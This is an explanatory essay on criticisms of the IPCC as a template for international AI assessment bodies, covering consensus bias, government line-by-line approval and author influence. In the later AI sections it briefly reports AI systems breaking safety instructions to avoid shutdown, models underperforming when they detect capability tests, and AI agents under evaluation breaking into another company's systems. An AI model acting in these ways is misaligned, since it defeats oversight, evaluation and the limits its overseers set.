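# Criticisms of the IPCC as a model for assessing AI: cautious consensus, slow cycles and government approval

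## How does the IPCC work, and which AI bodies have followed it?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published research on climate change for the world's governments. It is also the model people most often suggest for informing governments about what artificial intelligence can do and how dangerous it is. Two international bodies now do that work: the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a British summit in 2023, and a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Scholars have criticised the IPCC for years, but the newer bodies copied only some of its features, and how much the criticisms matter for AI depends partly on which ones.

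### Governments decide, scientists write

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. The panel's members are governments rather than scientists, and 195 countries belong to it, according to the IPCC (2024). The IPCC explains that their representatives meet in a Plenary at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the rules of procedure, and the scope and outline of each report. The Plenary also elects the Bureau, made up of climate experts from every region who guide the scientific work through one assessment cycle, the period in which the IPCC produces a full set of reports.

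Scientists write the reports without pay from the IPCC. They review published research without doing new research of their own, judge how far it agrees, and attach a defined term such as "high confidence" to each finding. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III how to cut emissions. A separate task force develops methods that countries use to count their greenhouse gases.

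The IPCC describes its assessments as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The reports may project the effects of different levels of emissions or compare the costs of different responses, but they do not recommend which response governments should choose. Governments nonetheless use the reports directly in the UN climate negotiations, where they decide how to respond.

### How a report comes about

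The sixth assessment report (AR6) shows the order of events, most clearly in its volume on physical science. Most of the dates below come from *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

Governments elected the Bureau for AR6 in October 2015. A scoping meeting came next. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate experts for such a meeting, the Bureau chooses among them, and the chosen experts draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether the work should go ahead and agrees the outline, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* page. It approved the chapter outlines for all three AR6 working groups in Montreal in September 2017. Governments therefore help decide what a report covers before anyone starts writing it.

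Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau chooses among them. Coordinating lead authors and lead authors are responsible for the chapters, and they bring in contributing authors for narrower subjects.

The authors' drafts then go through three rounds of review:

1. Experts comment on the first draft. For the AR6 physical science volume, the IPCC's *Review and Scoping process of the Working group I contribution* gives the dates as 29 April to 23 June 2019.
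2. Governments and experts both comment on the second draft, in this case from 2 March 2020.
3. Governments alone comment on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials will actually read.

Authors have to give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments properly.

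Government delegates and authors then meet to settle the summary, which governments approve line by line. Governments "accept" the full chapters as what the IPCC calls a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without going through the text. The approval session for the physical science volume ran online from 26 July to 6 August 2021, almost four years after the Panel had agreed the outline.

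The other two working groups finished in February and April 2022. A synthesis report then combined all three volumes with the cycle's three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice. Governments approved its summary in Interlaken, Switzerland, on 19 March 2023, completing AR6. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) report in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that AR6 involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, working from 2015 to 2023. The result ran to around 8,000 pages.

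### Why people admire it

In 2007 the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize with former US vice-president Al Gore for building up and spreading knowledge about man-made climate change. It is known for being thorough, but few other thorough scientific reviews carry as much weight with diplomats. Buck and colleagues attribute this difference to the IPCC's process. Hundreds of scientists from different disciplines reach a shared understanding, and then a subset of them agrees on an official account with governments. When the same governments later negotiate climate policy, they usually do not dispute that account, which would be hard to do after approving it.

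On this explanation, the IPCC owes much of its political authority to government involvement, which also draws some of the heaviest criticism. Anyone who wants to copy the IPCC for AI has to decide whether to give governments the same role.

### The proposals of 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) sketched four institutions that the world might need. Its eleven authors came from universities and from the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They saw the IPCC as a possible template for one of the four, a "Commission on Frontier AI" ("frontier" AI means the most capable systems of the day), and hoped to borrow its ability to produce consensus. Experts disagreed sharply about what advanced AI would bring, and some dangers might call for international action before they had materialised. The authors thought such action would be easier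 if an internationally representative group of experts had agreed on the risks. They also liked the IPCC's rule of staying relevant to policy without prescribing it.

Ho and colleagues were far from sure that an AI commission would work. They noted that the AR6 physical science volume had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI had nothing like that depth. A commission might have to stimulate the science as well as summarise it, for instance by holding workshops and publishing research agendas. They also worried that experts nominated by states, as the IPCC's are, would have no established discipline comparable to climate science to shield them from national interests. They said a commission might adopt line-by-line approval if legitimacy were its main concern, but concluded that a body with broad political representation might fail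 to build consensus, and that the pace of AI might favour "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels".

The idea reached a wider public that October through *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), a Financial Times article by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. It argued that politicians were about to regulate something they did not understand. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a body that would regularly tell governments which models existed, what they could do, and where they might be in three years. What they liked most about the IPCC was that it does no primary research and makes no policy proposals, which they argued lets it avoid the conflicts of interest that a more active body would face. They also argued that an AI version would be cheap.

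Suleyman and Schmidt wanted researchers to run the new body, "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and held up the IPCC as the example. This was a selective picture of the IPCC. Scientists write its reports, but government delegates in its Plenary set its budget, agree its outlines and approve its summaries. In effect, Suleyman and Schmidt were asking for a version of the IPCC in which governments didn't have these powers.

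A fuller version followed eight days later, on 27 October, when Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out design principles for such a panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The seven signatories included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Their panel would have global membership, deal only with safety and security, and have no power to regulate or make policy. It would have stable funding to protect its analysis from outside pressure.

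Two of their principles have no real counterpart in an IPCC assessment. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel able to share detailed information, and it would help produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed. Both principles respond to the fact that private companies do much of the leading work in AI and need not publish it, a difficulty climate scientists mostly do not have.

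### The International AI Safety Report

Within a week of that proposal, governments had commissioned something similar. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, attended by 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out its mandate, which was to summarise existing research without producing new material or making policy recommendations. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and was one of Ho's co-authors. Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes the project as inspired by the IPCC.

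An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 writers produces the text. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member of the panel. The United States had attended the Bletchley summit but did not nominate a member.

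The nominees give technical feedback, but Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had "full discretion" over the content. The panel tries to reach consensus, but the principles in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice allow the report to record dissenting views where differences persist.

The Bletchley mandate did not set a yearly schedule for the International AI Safety Report. In October 2025 its team introduced "Key Updates", shorter papers on particular developments, because the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report. The 2026 edition is also narrower than its predecessor. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement a newer United Nations body.

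### The UN AI Panel

That newer body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel). Governments committed to creating it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the UN General Assembly established it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

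The resolution requires the Panel to produce one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase taken from the IPCC. The Panel may also publish thematic briefs, which are short papers on urgent matters, whenever it sees a need. Military uses of AI are outside its remit.

Negotiators disagreed over the Panel's independence from governments. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel through administrative guidance and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries resisted any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed operating rules, so they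 adopted a vague resolution that left open how the Panel would set its procedures. At the IPCC, the Plenary of governments decides such rules.

The Secretary-General's office received more than 2,600 applications, and the Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. The United States objected. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, its representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that might come under the influence of authoritarian states. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs.

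The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed and in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Its first thematic brief followed on 21 September and examined an incident from that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief's press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments do keep one form of control, since the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

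| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Unpaid scientists, over 700 of them for AR6 | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members in their personal capacity |
| Frequency | One full set of reports per cycle, recently six to seven years or more | About once a year, plus Key Updates | Once a year, plus thematic briefs |
| Role of governments | Agree the outline, nominate authors, review drafts, approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and hear updates from the co-chairs |

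Like the IPCC, both AI bodies assess existing research without recommending policy, but they do not require governments to approve the text, and they report far more often.

Critics of the IPCC make four main complaints:

- Its search for consensus leads it to understate the danger.
- Governments weaken its summaries when they negotiate the wording.
- Its reports take so long that they are partly out of date when they appear.
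- It gives too little weight to researchers and evidence from poorer countries.

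## Does seeking consensus make an assessment understate the danger?

In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to understate the danger, though people who doubt that climate change is serious have long accused them of alarmism. They proposed that scientists ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic conclusion than a dull one, so their estimates tend to be too mild. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". They also suspected that the tendency is stronger when scientists write an assessment together, as they do for the IPCC, than when they work alone.

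### The argument for a cautious bias

Brysse and colleagues started from other researchers' comparisons of IPCC projections with later events. In its third report, in 2001, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by an average of less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Temperature stayed in the upper part of the projected range. A 2009 review found that Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking much faster than in any of the models behind AR4. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

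Two of the authors also interviewed scientists between 2008 and 2011. Keynyn Brysse talked to ozone researchers and people who had written assessments, and Jessica O'Reilly talked to specialists on the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses about future climate change were often more severe than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two of those reports, thought that every one of them had underplayed the more extreme possibilities. He put this down partly to the way industry had vilified Ben Santer, lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity.

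Brysse and colleagues think scientists tend to understate danger because they fear overestimating it more than underestimating it. A scientist who raises a false alarm gets a reputation for crying wolf, while one who misses a danger usually faces milder consequences. A general fear of being wrong doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because it would make scientists worry as much about guessing too low as about guessing too high. Staying close to colleagues' estimates doesn't explain it either, because that should produce errors in both directions.

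Brysse and colleagues trace scientists' tendency to understate danger to the values of science itself. Scientists prize restraint and detachment, so they are suspicious of findings that stir strong feelings. Their statistical conventions also guard more carefully against seeing an effect that isn't there than against missing a real one. Political attacks add to the tendency, but Brysse and colleagues doubt that politics is the root cause, because they found similar reluctance where no industry had anything at stake. In the 1980s, for example, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed off the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational.

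### The ozone hole that didn't appear

In January 1992 NASA researchers found very high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, a sign that severe ozone loss might follow when sunlight returned. The agency warned in a press release that an ozone hole like the Antarctic one could open that spring. The science behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected, so the high-altitude clouds on which key ozone-destroying reactions take place did not form. Without them, no hole opened.

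The Washington Times accused NASA of causing panic for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another government agency compared the affair to Chicken Little. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no similar case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too undramatic. In the winter of 2010–11, after a long cold spell in the stratosphere, the Arctic did get an ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

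### The ice sheets in AR4

A rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over a period of centuries to millennia. In the decade before AR4 came out in 2007, researchers saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than their models had simulated. AR4's authors therefore had to project sea level while knowing that the models dealt badly with the flow of ice into the sea. Brysse and colleagues identify at least four things they could have done:

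1. Use the models anyway and explain their faults.
2. Make several rough estimates by simpler methods, and publish all of them with a discussion of how credible each was.
3. Leave out any speeding up of the ice, and present the result as a probable lower bound.
4. Add up what they could calculate reasonably well (the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and melting on the surface of the ice sheets) and assume that the ice would go on flowing much as before.

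They chose the fourth, which gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 m by 2100. They stated what they had left out, but a range with an upper limit looks more complete than a lower bound does. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to 2 m. Some of that work had missed the IPCC's deadline, although the writing team had seen some of its methods and findings.

Several AR4 authors told the interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true, and that it is too early to know whether the range was too low. They object that the group, lacking good evidence, settled on a less alarming option than the alternatives.

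### What happens when everyone has to agree

Some of the same researchers returned to the ice-sheet case in a book, *Discerning Experts*, and summarised the book in a Scientific American article, *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. They attribute much of the underestimation to scientists' wish to speak with one voice. Scientists worry that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing, so they look for statements that everyone can accept. Nearly all the experts agreed that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate as the climate warmed. Some thought this could happen fairly soon, some thought it lay far in the future, and others thought the data were too poor to say. The experts reported that it would probably happen in the long run, because everyone could accept that.

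Whether agreement lowers an estimate depends on the sentence that people are agreeing to, however. Suppose that ten experts each name the highest sea-level rise they consider possible by 2100. Their answers, in metres, are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the median is 0.85. Now ask how many of them would accept each of two statements:

| Height | "The sea could rise this much" | "The sea will not rise more than this" |
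|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.85 m | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 1.0 m | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 2.0 m | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

If the group publishes only what all ten members accept, it can say that the sea could rise by 0.5 m, though nine of them think it could rise further. If the same ten people, with the same views, have to name a ceiling instead, the lowest one they all accept is 2 m, which nine of them think is too high.

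Requiring unanimity therefore leads to understatement when the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that something bad could happen. Brysse and colleagues say scientists tend to put it there. An engineer designing a sea wall would put it on whoever claims that the wall is high enough. The group could also publish the spread of opinion, and tell readers that four in ten experts think a rise of 1 m is possible. *Discerning Experts* makes a similar recommendation, that assessors stop treating consensus as a goal and report serious disagreements along with the reasons for them.

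The IPCC already allows for some disagreement. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that IPCC authors seek agreement through discussion instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they may describe alternative interpretations.

AR6 also handled the ice sheets differently from AR4. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100. It added that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out, though confidence in that figure was low. According to ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), researchers writing in a Royal Society journal in April 2026 want the IPCC to keep reporting such unlikely but severe outcomes in AR7, because ice-sheet models may still underestimate the rise.

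### Does the record show a bias?

The evidence available in 2013 was fairly thin. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of earlier analyses and acknowledged that at least two of them used much the same data. The sea-level comparison covered only 13 years, which is short for judging a long-term trend. Some of their examples also count against the idea that the IPCC understates the danger. They cite a 2008 paper by Roger Pielke Jr., who found that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred. The IPCC had also been somewhat more forceful about hurricanes than a group of ten experts with widely differing views.

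*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked temperature more systematically, comparing 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the warming that followed up to 2017. Ten were consistent with observations, four had projected too much warming and three too little. All seven that missed came from individual research papers. The projections from the IPCC's first three reports were consistent with observations, and AR4's was too recent to judge. Pielke's finding about the first report can still be right, since a projection can be on the high side and within the margin of error.

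A temperature projection can also be wrong because its authors misjudged future emissions, even if their physics was right. Hausfather and colleagues allowed for this by comparing how much warming each model produced for a given change in greenhouse gases and other human influences. By that test, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. Neither test shows a tendency towards caution.

Sea level gives Brysse and colleagues more support, though later work has weakened that too. Torbjörn Törnqvist and a colleague compared about thirty years of satellite measurements with the projections in the IPCC's second report, from the mid-1990s. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* quotes Törnqvist as "quite amazed" by how good the early projections were. heise online's *Climate change* reports that the IPCC's most likely value was 8 cm and the sea rose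 by 9 cm. But the projection was 2 cm too low for melting ice sheets, so it must have been about 1 cm too high for everything else, and the total was accurate partly because these errors offset each other.

Other critics think the IPCC exaggerates. James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, called Eric Schmidt's proposal for an AI version of the IPCC a "historic mistake". In CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, Broughel argued that IPCC reports are too pessimistic and that official consensus encourages groupthink. The statement doesn't identify any projection that turned out too high. Still, pressure to conform could silence either optimists or pessimists, depending on which group is in the minority.

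A critic writing in the magazine Asterisk complains that thousands of studies a year use an emissions scenario called RCP8.5, which climate scientists have treated as "business as usual" even though it assumes a sixfold increase in coal use per person by 2100. An assessment that draws on these studies could overstate future damage, however cautious its authors are. The same critic thinks the IPCC has been more careful than many campaigners about extreme weather, and points out that AR6 found no major worldwide shift in hurricanes, droughts, floods or wildfires.

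The record supports a narrower claim than the one Brysse and colleagues made. The IPCC's temperature projections have held up well, but it underestimated the loss of ice, which scientists understood poorly. The risks of advanced AI look more like ice loss than temperature, because experts disagree widely about them, the worst outcomes are far from the central estimates, and there is little past data.

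### Which way would an AI assessment lean?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at which 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed an IPCC for AI. They liked the idea of a central body that would draw together many independently built risk models. But Jackson and colleagues warn that the IPCC's consensus structure has exposed it to government pressure, and that its reports have understated the pace of climate change. They argue that an AI body would face similar pressure because AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down their own systems' risks.

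Their statement about the IPCC is too sweeping, given how well its temperature projections have done, but the worry about AI doesn't depend on that statement. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share.

The methods can also lead to low estimates, because a risk model covers only the scenarios that its builders thought of and had time to include. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues note that a lower bound may be good enough for deciding which safeguards to work on first. A government setting a limit on acceptable risk may need an upper bound, as the engineer with the sea wall does.

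Some pressures push towards overstating the danger. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that warnings about human extinction work as free advertising for AI companies, because they make the products sound powerful. A company could therefore benefit from exaggerating what AI in general can do while insisting that its own systems are safe.

Test results can also mislead in both directions. The UN AI Panel points out that a model may look more capable than it is because it has memorised the answers to a public test. A model may also underperform when it detects a test of dangerous abilities, making it look safer than it is.

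### The UN AI Panel's stark consensus

An assessment that seeks consensus can still reach strong conclusions, as the Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 did. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The members wrote that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

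They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it only when it is too late. This is an argument against the habit Brysse and colleagues criticise, because demanding extra proof of a dramatic danger uses up the time people have to prevent it.

A commentary from Fudan University praised experts from different countries and disciplines for reaching so much agreement so quickly. The Panel's rules probably helped. It claimed only a "broad consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point, so one reluctant member had less power to hold back a finding. Governments did not have to approve the text either.

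The wording will also have helped the members agree, since people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both accept that it "may" happen. The report is good evidence that 40 experts can agree on alarming language, but readers can't tell from that sentence how likely the members think a catastrophe is, or how much their estimates differ.

Bommasani thinks AI researchers should put more effort into reaching agreement. Writing before the UN AI Panel existed, Bommasani found many sources of evidence for AI policy and a few efforts to summarise it, but a "complete void" in forming scientific consensus. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best summary available and thinks it should only report agreement that already exists. Bommasani would give the task of building more agreement to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew over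 16,000 people in 2024.

Bommasani wants debate and uncertainty to be central to the process, and doesn't expect researchers to agree on everything. Even so, the advice in *Discerning Experts* to let consensus emerge or not seems safer for AI. When experts are this divided, a group that sets out to agree may settle on wording as vague as "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Jackson and colleagues suggest maintaining several risk models and treating the differences between them as information. Two models might give very different figures for the expected damage but both show that the same safeguard would help most, and a government could act on that finding.

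Salvaggio objects mainly to the UN AI Panel's definition of AI, which the Panel agreed on without dispute. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored "designed to operate" in its AI Act a year later. The Panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio considers this wording political, although it sounds neutral, because governments that rely on it may overlook the people responsible for AI.

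This is a fair criticism of the definition, but less so of the whole report. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the Panel elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. It also reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that these companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

AI assessments are much harder to score against outcomes than temperature projections were. Jackson and colleagues write that AI risk modelling lacks this kind of check because the catastrophes it models have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. The assessments are also very new.

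Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check than forecasts of danger. The UN AI Panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. Those experts' forecasts were too conservative, but they concerned a capability rather than a danger. The Panel's warning about catastrophe is almost impossible to check. The Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026 fits the Panel's concerns about control, but the absence of such an incident would not have proved the warning wrong. Researchers could test whether the Panel leans towards caution or alarm only if it published probabilities with dates attached.

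## How much do governments change when they approve the summary?

Governments usually make a Summary for Policymakers longer when they approve it, and much of what they add is explanation and examples. They have also removed findings that the authors wanted to keep, mainly on subjects that could weaken a country's position in climate negotiations. The rules make it much easier to remove a finding than to change what it says.

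### What the rules allow

All the governments present have to agree to each line of the summary, but they endorse the rest of a report more loosely. The IPCC explains that they adopt the longer synthesis report section by section. Once governments have accepted a working group's full chapters, authors may change the chapters only to make small corrections or to keep them consistent with the approved summary. Authors have to list the changes made for consistency in writing.

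An approval session normally takes about a week. The chair puts a passage on a screen, and the authors responsible for it sit on the podium. Delegates ask questions and propose changes, and the authors say whether each proposal fits the chapter that the passage summarizes. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens when delegates still object. If only a few object, they meet the authors in a "huddle", often at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, which can last for days. The passage then goes back to the full meeting, where governments agree to it, delete it or record their disagreement.

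Authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support, and De Pryck writes that overruling them would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But they can't make governments keep a sentence, even an accurate one. A government that dislikes a finding therefore has little hope of reversing it, but may manage to soften it, add a caveat or remove it, especially late in the week when everyone wants to finish.

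*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) gives examples of changes that governments have requested. China and Saudi Arabia suggested, unsuccessfully, removing "very" from AR4's statement that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. In the IPCC's vocabulary, that would have lowered the stated probability from at least 90% to at least 66%. During the approval of AR6's summary on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia asked seven times to add "unabated" to sentences about reducing emissions. A sentence about "unabated" fossil fuels doesn't apply to plants that capture their carbon dioxide, so adding the word makes the sentence compatible with continuing to burn oil and gas.

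Authors also have some leverage. Governments dislike being named as dissenters in a published summary. In 1995 Saudi Arabia dropped an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. In AR5, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis summary. The philosopher John Broome, one of its authors, recalls that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign.

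### How much the text changes

The most detailed measurements come from Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. For all eight summaries from AR4 and AR5, they compared the draft that governments received for written comment with the version that governments approved. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%.

They also classified all 886 changes to AR5's summary on impacts and adaptation. The authors made 598 of these before the session, in response to written comments, and 288 during it. The earlier changes mostly dealt with clarity, scientific rigour and explanation, while those made during the session more often added examples or showed what a finding meant for policy. Governments and authors together made some summaries easier to read and others harder. On several measures, the resulting summaries were about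 as readable as professionally edited World Bank reports.

These findings are fairly reassuring, but they come partly from insiders. Chris Field, who co-wrote the study, had co-chaired the working group that wrote the summary it examined most closely, and the team itself judged the purpose of each change. Word counts are also a poor measure of importance, since a single word such as "unabated" can matter a lot. A longer summary isn't always better, either. AR6's summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make its messages harder to spread.

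Mach and colleagues did find large cuts where governments could not agree. These are some of the most sensitive passages in AR5:

| Subject | Words in the draft | Words after approval |
|---|---|---|
| The apparent slowdown in surface warming | 54 | 128 |
| Global economic damage | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change, impacts summary | 445 | 593 |
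| Box on "dangerous" climate change, synthesis summary | 156 | 0 |

Both boxes dealt with Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which commits countries to preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Governments expanded one and deleted the other in the same year, so the subject alone can't explain the different outcomes. Mach and colleagues think the skill of the chairs and the mood of the meeting matter a lot.

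### The country groups that disappeared in 2014

The best-known dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve AR5's summary on cutting emissions. The same governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had binding targets, but emissions in some developing countries had since grown rapidly. Developed countries wanted to revisit this division, and several large developing countries wanted to keep it.

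The draft summary included figures that grouped countries by region or income and showed each group's emissions. Grouping by income would separate fast-growing middle-income economies from the poorest countries, which the Kyoto division did not do.

Hughes quotes written comments that governments submitted beforehand. One reviewer, whose comment Hughes groups with developed-country positions, called it "biased and factually incorrect" to say that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change. The reviewer pointed out that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft focused on total emissions in recent years and left out historical emissions per person. Both sets of figures can be right, and the governments were arguing over which ones ministers would see first.

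A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. Countries that opposed the income groups worried that policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations. Governments then deleted all the disputed figures and paragraphs. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten separate panels.

The analysis stayed in the full report, but governments also deleted the summary's references to it, so anyone who read only the summary would not have known where to look. The authors published the missing figures in a set of articles in the journal Science, suggesting that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers.

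The section on international cooperation lost two-thirds of its words at the same session. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped draft it, sent the IPCC's leadership a letter of complaint and then published the letter. Some commentators took this as an attack on the IPCC as a whole, or even on climate science. Stavins replied in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that he was criticizing only what government approval had done to that one section.

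In these deletions, governments removed information about who was producing the emissions and how well countries were cooperating to reduce them. The deletions did not make climate change look less dangerous. Scientists' own caution is a separate failing, and changing it would not have prevented the deletions.

### Which governments get their way?

The IPCC publishes the written comments that governments send in before a session, so researchers can check which government asked for what. In an early conference draft, *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2024) analyzed the comments on AR6's summary on cutting emissions. They paired each of the summary's 135 paragraphs with each country that had commented on the summary. Governments whose economies depended more on oil were more likely to comment on the substance of a paragraph. Each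 extra percentage point of GDP from oil was associated with an increase of 1 to 8 percentage points in that likelihood, depending on which other factors they controlled for.

This is only evidence about who tries to influence the text, and it is inconclusive. In most versions of the model, countries with more coal revenue also sent more purely editorial comments, which would not protect a coal industry, so some of these countries may simply review drafts more thoroughly. Small island states, which want stronger language, were also among the most active.

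In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, the same two researchers (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) then looked at which government comments on the same draft succeeded. They started with all 4,954 and set aside those that dealt only with grammar or covered several points at once, along with the European Union's, which left 3,646. Coders compared the text before and after, and counted a comment as successful if the authors had changed anything in response. Authors acted on 31% of the comments, and 8% led to a deletion.

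Crippa and Bayer next identified which authors were responsible for each passage and where they worked. They compared different countries' comments on the same passage, allowing for some countries' comments being more successful overall. Authors were more likely to act on a comment from a country where some of them worked. For example, academics at British institutions made up 12% of the team behind a paragraph on energy demand. According to the model, this made the team about 9 percentage points more likely to act on a British comment on that paragraph. Where academics working in the commenting country made up a third of the team, the increase was about 20 points. The evidence on deletions was weaker.

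Direct pressure from governments doesn't seem to be the reason. It should work best on ministry employees, but Crippa and Bayer found no clear effect for authors who worked outside universities and research institutes. Crippa and Bayer think academics favour their own governments because this may help them win appointments, raise their profile or attract research money.

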